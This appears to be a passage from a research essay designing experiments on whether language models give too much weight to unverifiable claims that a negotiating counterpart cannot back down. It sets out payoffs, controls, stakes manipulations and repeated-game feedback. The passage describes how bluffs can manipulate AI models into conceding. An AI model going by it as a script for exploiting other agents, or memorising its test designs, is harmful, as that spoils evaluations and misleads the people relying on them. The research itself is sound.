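The first row is the main test. A model that yields there more often after the claim than when the speaker says nothing is giving the claim too much weight. If the claim makes the model yield with probability *y*, the model loses 3*y* points on average, and a flexible speaker gains 4*y*. The second and third rows show whether the model discounts such claims by the right amount or ignores them all. A further version should leave out the share of flexible speakers who make the claim and say only that anyone may say anything. The model would then have to work out that every flexible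 speaker has a reason to lie, as it would in a real negotiation.

An experiment on such claims would need several controls. The experimenter should certify to some listeners that the speaker is bound, and to others that the speaker is flexible. A model should yield to the bound speaker and hold against the flexible one. If it doesn't, it has misunderstood the game, and its response to an unproved claim means little. Another group should read an irrelevant sentence, since Qwen's behavior changed even after remarks about the sky. The experiment should also test many wordings of the claim, alongside the stated plan "I will hold".

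GPT-5.2 apparently distrusted the Llamas' announcements but stayed home anyway, so the test has to separate belief from caution. Lowering the listener's payoff from a collision to −15 reduces the yield threshold from 0.8 to 0.2. If the prior is 0.5 and all speakers make the claim, the listener should then switch from holding to yielding, but its stated probability should stay at 0.5. If a model's stated probability rises with the stakes, its estimate is mixing up how bad a collision would be with how likely it is.

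Tests should present the same payoffs both as bare numbers and in a story, such as a price negotiation. Cobben and colleagues found that adding explicit payoffs to their scenarios made models' play more self-interested, so a model that correctly discounts claims in a numerical game might still concede to a supplier who says that head office won't let him lower the price.

Repeating the game would show whether models learn to discount these claims, as the students in Granada did. But a successful bluff leaves no evidence that it was a bluff, so a model that starts out credulous may never discover its mistake. Half of the listeners should therefore be told the speaker's type after every round, while the other half learn only what the speaker's move reveals.
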